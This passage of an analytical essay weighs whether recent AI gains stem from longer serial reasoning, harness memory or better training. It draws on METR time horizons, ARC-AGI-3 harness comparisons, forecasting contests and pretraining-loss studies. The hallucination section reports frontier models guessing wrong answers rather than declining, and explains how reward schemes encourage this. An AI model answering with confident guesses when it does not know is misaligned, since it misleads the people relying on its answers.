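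The cleaner evidence comes from much smaller models. In Sharma and Chopra's comparison, attempts that each continued from the last beat separate attempts by a much larger margin in mathematics than in science. This suggests that extra serial steps help more in some fields than in others, although the token limits probably exaggerated the gap.

### Software and the length of tasks

The best-known measure of AI progress in software is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in 2025. To measure how long tasks take, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of them and averages the times of their successful attempts, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

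METR only counts a task as long if people couldn't easily split it up. Solving 1,000 one-hour math problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could solve them all in an hour. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. This makes METR's time horizon one of the few benchmarks designed around serial work.

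*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is 540 times GPT-5.5's three-minute horizon without written reasoning, but we can't attribute the whole difference to serial thinking, because the longer horizon comes from newer models working on different tasks, and these models can also run programs and read the error messages.

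The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis of its earlier data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4.

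*How to game the METR plot* argues that many of the longer tasks in METR's benchmark involve cybersecurity and machine learning, which AI companies train their models to do, so the trend may not carry over to other work. It also notes that one important range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, so getting one or two more right could raise a model's horizon considerably. METR has since added longer tasks, which helps with the small sample but not with the overlap between the tasks and the training.

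METR also found that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It attributes much of this to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. They also type code faster than people. Some of the agents' speed is therefore a result of their ability, not a cause of it.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

A model can do well on software tasks partly because it has read so many programs. The ARC-AGI tests are designed to limit that advantage by giving every puzzle its own rule. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles of the first two versions with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

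According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize compares machines with about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this gave luck too much influence.

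The score depends on how many actions a player takes in the game. A player who thinks for an hour before every move loses no points for it, so faster hardware can't raise the score directly and can only make long thinking more practical.

ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, each with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and determines what the model can see and remember. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so the model can keep using them.

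| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

In the standard harness, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the score by 45 points. With the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference, partly because the scores were already close to 100%. Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort scored 34 points higher than Astra with maximum effort and only its own notes (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). In this test, the information the model could carry from one move to the next mattered more than how long it thought about each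 move.

A model set to "none" could still do serial work, because a game takes many turns and the model can write notes on each one and read them later. This might explain why the "none" setting beat low effort in the standard harness. A model that reasons a little may leave its conclusions in the hidden reasoning, which the harness then throws away, while a model without hidden reasoning has to put everything in its notes. This is a guess, but it fits the fact that the gap disappeared once the harness kept the reasoning.

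The effort setting is also a poor guide to the total amount of thinking. In both harnesses, maximum effort was the cheapest setting and the no-effort setting was the most expensive. The most likely reason is that a model that thinks little before each move needs many more moves, and it has to process the game again on every one.

OpenAI had already found the same effect in an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations tripled the score. With these changes, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Its original score was low partly because it kept losing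 its intermediate results.

The adapter changes two things, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes. With no reasoning effort, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still added 61 points. Most of that gain probably came from retaining more of the game. ARC Prize also found that runs with the adapter were about 3.66 times faster overall and used 49% fewer tokens in the cases both harnesses solved. Better communication made the system faster here because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

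ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the order of planned moves. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" describes changes to two coloured mechanisms. Goyal and Bengio would expect this kind of code from a narrow channel, which they argue forces a system to form abstractions. But widening the channel improved the results, even though the games were unfamiliar. This doesn't refute their argument, which is about what a system learns during training, because Astra had finished training before anyone changed its harness.

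At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. People still cost less. ARC Prize paid them about $12.78 per game attempted, mostly for their time. At electricity prices, the energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

Newer models have raised the scores under both conditions. Faisal gives these results for December 2026:

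| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Models can be compared fairly only within a column. Constantin notes that many reports of Astra's launch put its 99.9% with the adapter next to Sol's 7.8% without it, which made the improvement look much larger than it was. In the standard harness, Astra's 62.7% was still eight times Sol's score. That gain must come from the model, though it could reflect better training as well as better use of long reasoning.

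Much smaller systems have also done well, with some help from faster software. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in the foundation's annual competition, which limits hardware and time. The entry used an open model with 176 billion parameters and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on a single GPU. Its agents tested guesses about each game with short bursts of actions. They kept files of useful programs, confirmed rules and rejected ideas that they could read later.

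Frieder also compressed the model and used speculative decoding to produce tokens faster. Under a nine-hour limit, a faster agent can think more or try more ideas, so the extra speed could well have raised the score. But Frieder concludes that the result came from many choices together, and we can't tell from the total score how many points came from speed.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that a model's scores typically level off across the ARC tests as its thinking time increases. The tests cover a narrow kind of novelty, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth version in early 2027 to test whether systems can create new ideas.

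### Forecasting

Forecasting is a useful test of reasoning under uncertainty because nobody can look up the answers in advance. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring 2026 round, but a year before that round the professionals had led by 20 points.

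This is good evidence that the gains extend beyond mathematics and programming. It is poor evidence about serial thinking, because the bots' underlying models also improved, and because a bot can get more information by searching the news or work in parallel by averaging many separate forecasts. Forecasting also resembles mathematics in that developers can check the answers, though only after the event, and can train models on old questions with known outcomes.

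### Knowing what one does not know

A model that has never learned a fact can't usually recover it by thinking longer. The best response is to say that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on which a model can decline to answer. The hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16, its hallucination rate is 24/40, or 60%. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't produce the right one, so a model can answer most questions correctly and still have a high rate.

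In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on Artificial Analysis's overall index but guessed almost three times as often.

These figures show that long thinking doesn't reliably stop a model from guessing. But they come from different models, not from one model at several effort levels, so they don't show that thinking causes guessing. Training seems a likelier cause of the differences. If a developer rewards correct answers and gives the same zero for a wrong answer as for "I don't know", guessing always has the better expected result, even when the guess has only a 10% chance of being right. Longer thinking could even help such a model find a more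 convincing guess.

### Better training as a rival explanation

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Improvements in either stage could raise benchmark scores even if the model didn't think for longer.

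In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure that helps to separate the two. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes comparing models by their log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like", and we look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Repeating this for every token in a text gives

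loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ the probability the model gave to the correct token at position *i*. If it gives one token a probability of 50% and the next 20%, the loss is (0.69 + 1.61)/2, or 1.15. Better predictions give a lower loss.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises OpenAI's figures. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and 0.76 to 47%. OpenAI adds that a chain of thought does not reduce the loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also notes that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. When scores rise but the loss stays the same, then, better pretraining is an unlikely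 explanation.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

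The comparison rules out pretraining as the main cause, but it doesn't isolate the effect of serial thinking. Reinforcement learning taught o3 to write long chains of thought and also changed the weights the model uses on every pass. To separate these effects, researchers would have to test o3 at several lengths of thinking, including none.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compares OpenAI and Anthropic on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both changes, and that Anthropic adopted it later. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents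 that helped its researchers. The delay fits the first explanation well, but two companies are too few to rule out the second.

Pretraining also improved quickly in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Most of the striking results in mathematics came in this second period, so we can't attribute them to longer thinking alone.

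Researchers disagree about what caused the acceleration. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. On that view, the sudden fall in loss is mostly catching up, and the pace may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, partly because OpenAI measured the loss on its own code and newer models train on more code. Whatever the cause, the models became better predictors while also getting more time to reason.

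Another estimate covers models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, fitted the capability index of 19 reasoning models to two variables:

score = *a* + *b* · loss + *c* · release date

The term *c*, which measures how much models improve each year if their loss stays the same, was 6.9 points. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) happened outside pretraining. The result was similar whether loss was measured on code or on ordinary web text, which weakens Ord's objection, at least for open models.

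Ivanov's half includes longer thinking, better reinforcement learning and anything else that developers changed after pretraining. It doesn't measure the benefit of starting to reason in writing, because all 19 models already did that. The split between the two variables is also uncertain, because there are only 19 models and the newer ones generally have a lower loss.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more from the same amount of computation. He reports that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had usually assumed. To find the sources of such gains, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better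 data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. Neither gain requires a finished model to take faster steps or more of them.

The table sorts the main comparisons by what they hold fixed.

| Comparison | Same trained model? | Same tools and memory? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B on academic questions, without reasoning and with up to 8,192 tokens | Yes | Yes | 50.4% → 76.6% |
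| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, low and maximum effort, own notes only | Yes | Yes | 17.5% → 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, without and with the adapter | Yes | No | 62.7% → 98.6% |
| GPT-4o and o3 | No, but similar pretraining loss | Not stated | 127 → 149 |
| Time horizons in March 2025 and November 2026 | No | No | 1 hour → 27 hours |
| Forecasting bots in successive years | No | No | 20 points behind → tied |

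Only the first two rows, the first from Carlon and colleagues, isolate the amount of thinking. Both show large gains, but neither covers forecasting, research or long software projects.

Training and thinking also reinforce each other, so there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a problem takes 690 steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets 99% of steps right will solve it about once in 1,000 attempts, even with time for every step. Better training that raises this to 99.9% brings the chance of success to 50%, but only if the model can take all 690 steps. If it has to stop after 50, it still fails every time.

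### Work that is hard to check

The optimistic reading of the results as a whole is that reasoning is a general skill, so practice in mathematics and programming makes models better at almost everything. The sceptical reading is that models improve most where a computer can check their answers, because reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to decide what to reward.

Evidence from several fields supports the optimistic reading that the gains are broad. METR found similar exponential growth when it measured time horizons outside software. Kinniment and colleagues also see improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Forecasting bots caught up with professionals, and Astra learned games it had never seen. Together, these results would be hard to explain if models had only memorised the kinds of tasks they practised.

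But the same update from METR contains some of the best evidence for the sceptics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had earlier found that agents' work looks substantially worse when people judge it as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

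Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, takes a similar view. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls Astra impressive and welcomes its use of symbolic models of the games. But he expects it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to perform best where answers can be verified. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't settle this, since every action in its games has a predictable effect and the game itself determines whether the player has won.

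Both readings could be right, because a field can improve as quickly as software and still be far behind. Suppose the time horizon for some kind of judgment is 100 times shorter than for software, and both double every 3.6 months. The weaker field is then about 6.6 doublings, or two years, behind. METR expects horizons across economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The sceptical reading depends on the stronger claim that hard-to-check fields also improve more slowly, and two judgment tasks measured at one time can't establish a rate of improvement.

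Extra serial steps will probably help less in these fields because models get less feedback on their work. A model that writes a program can run it and use any error messages to fix it, but a model that designs a test for other AI systems gets no such signal and may use its extra tokens to elaborate a bad idea. Running METR's judgment tasks with one model at several effort levels would test this. If the scores stayed flat while the same model's programming scores rose, the obstacle would be the lack of feedback, and faster thinking would do little to remove it.
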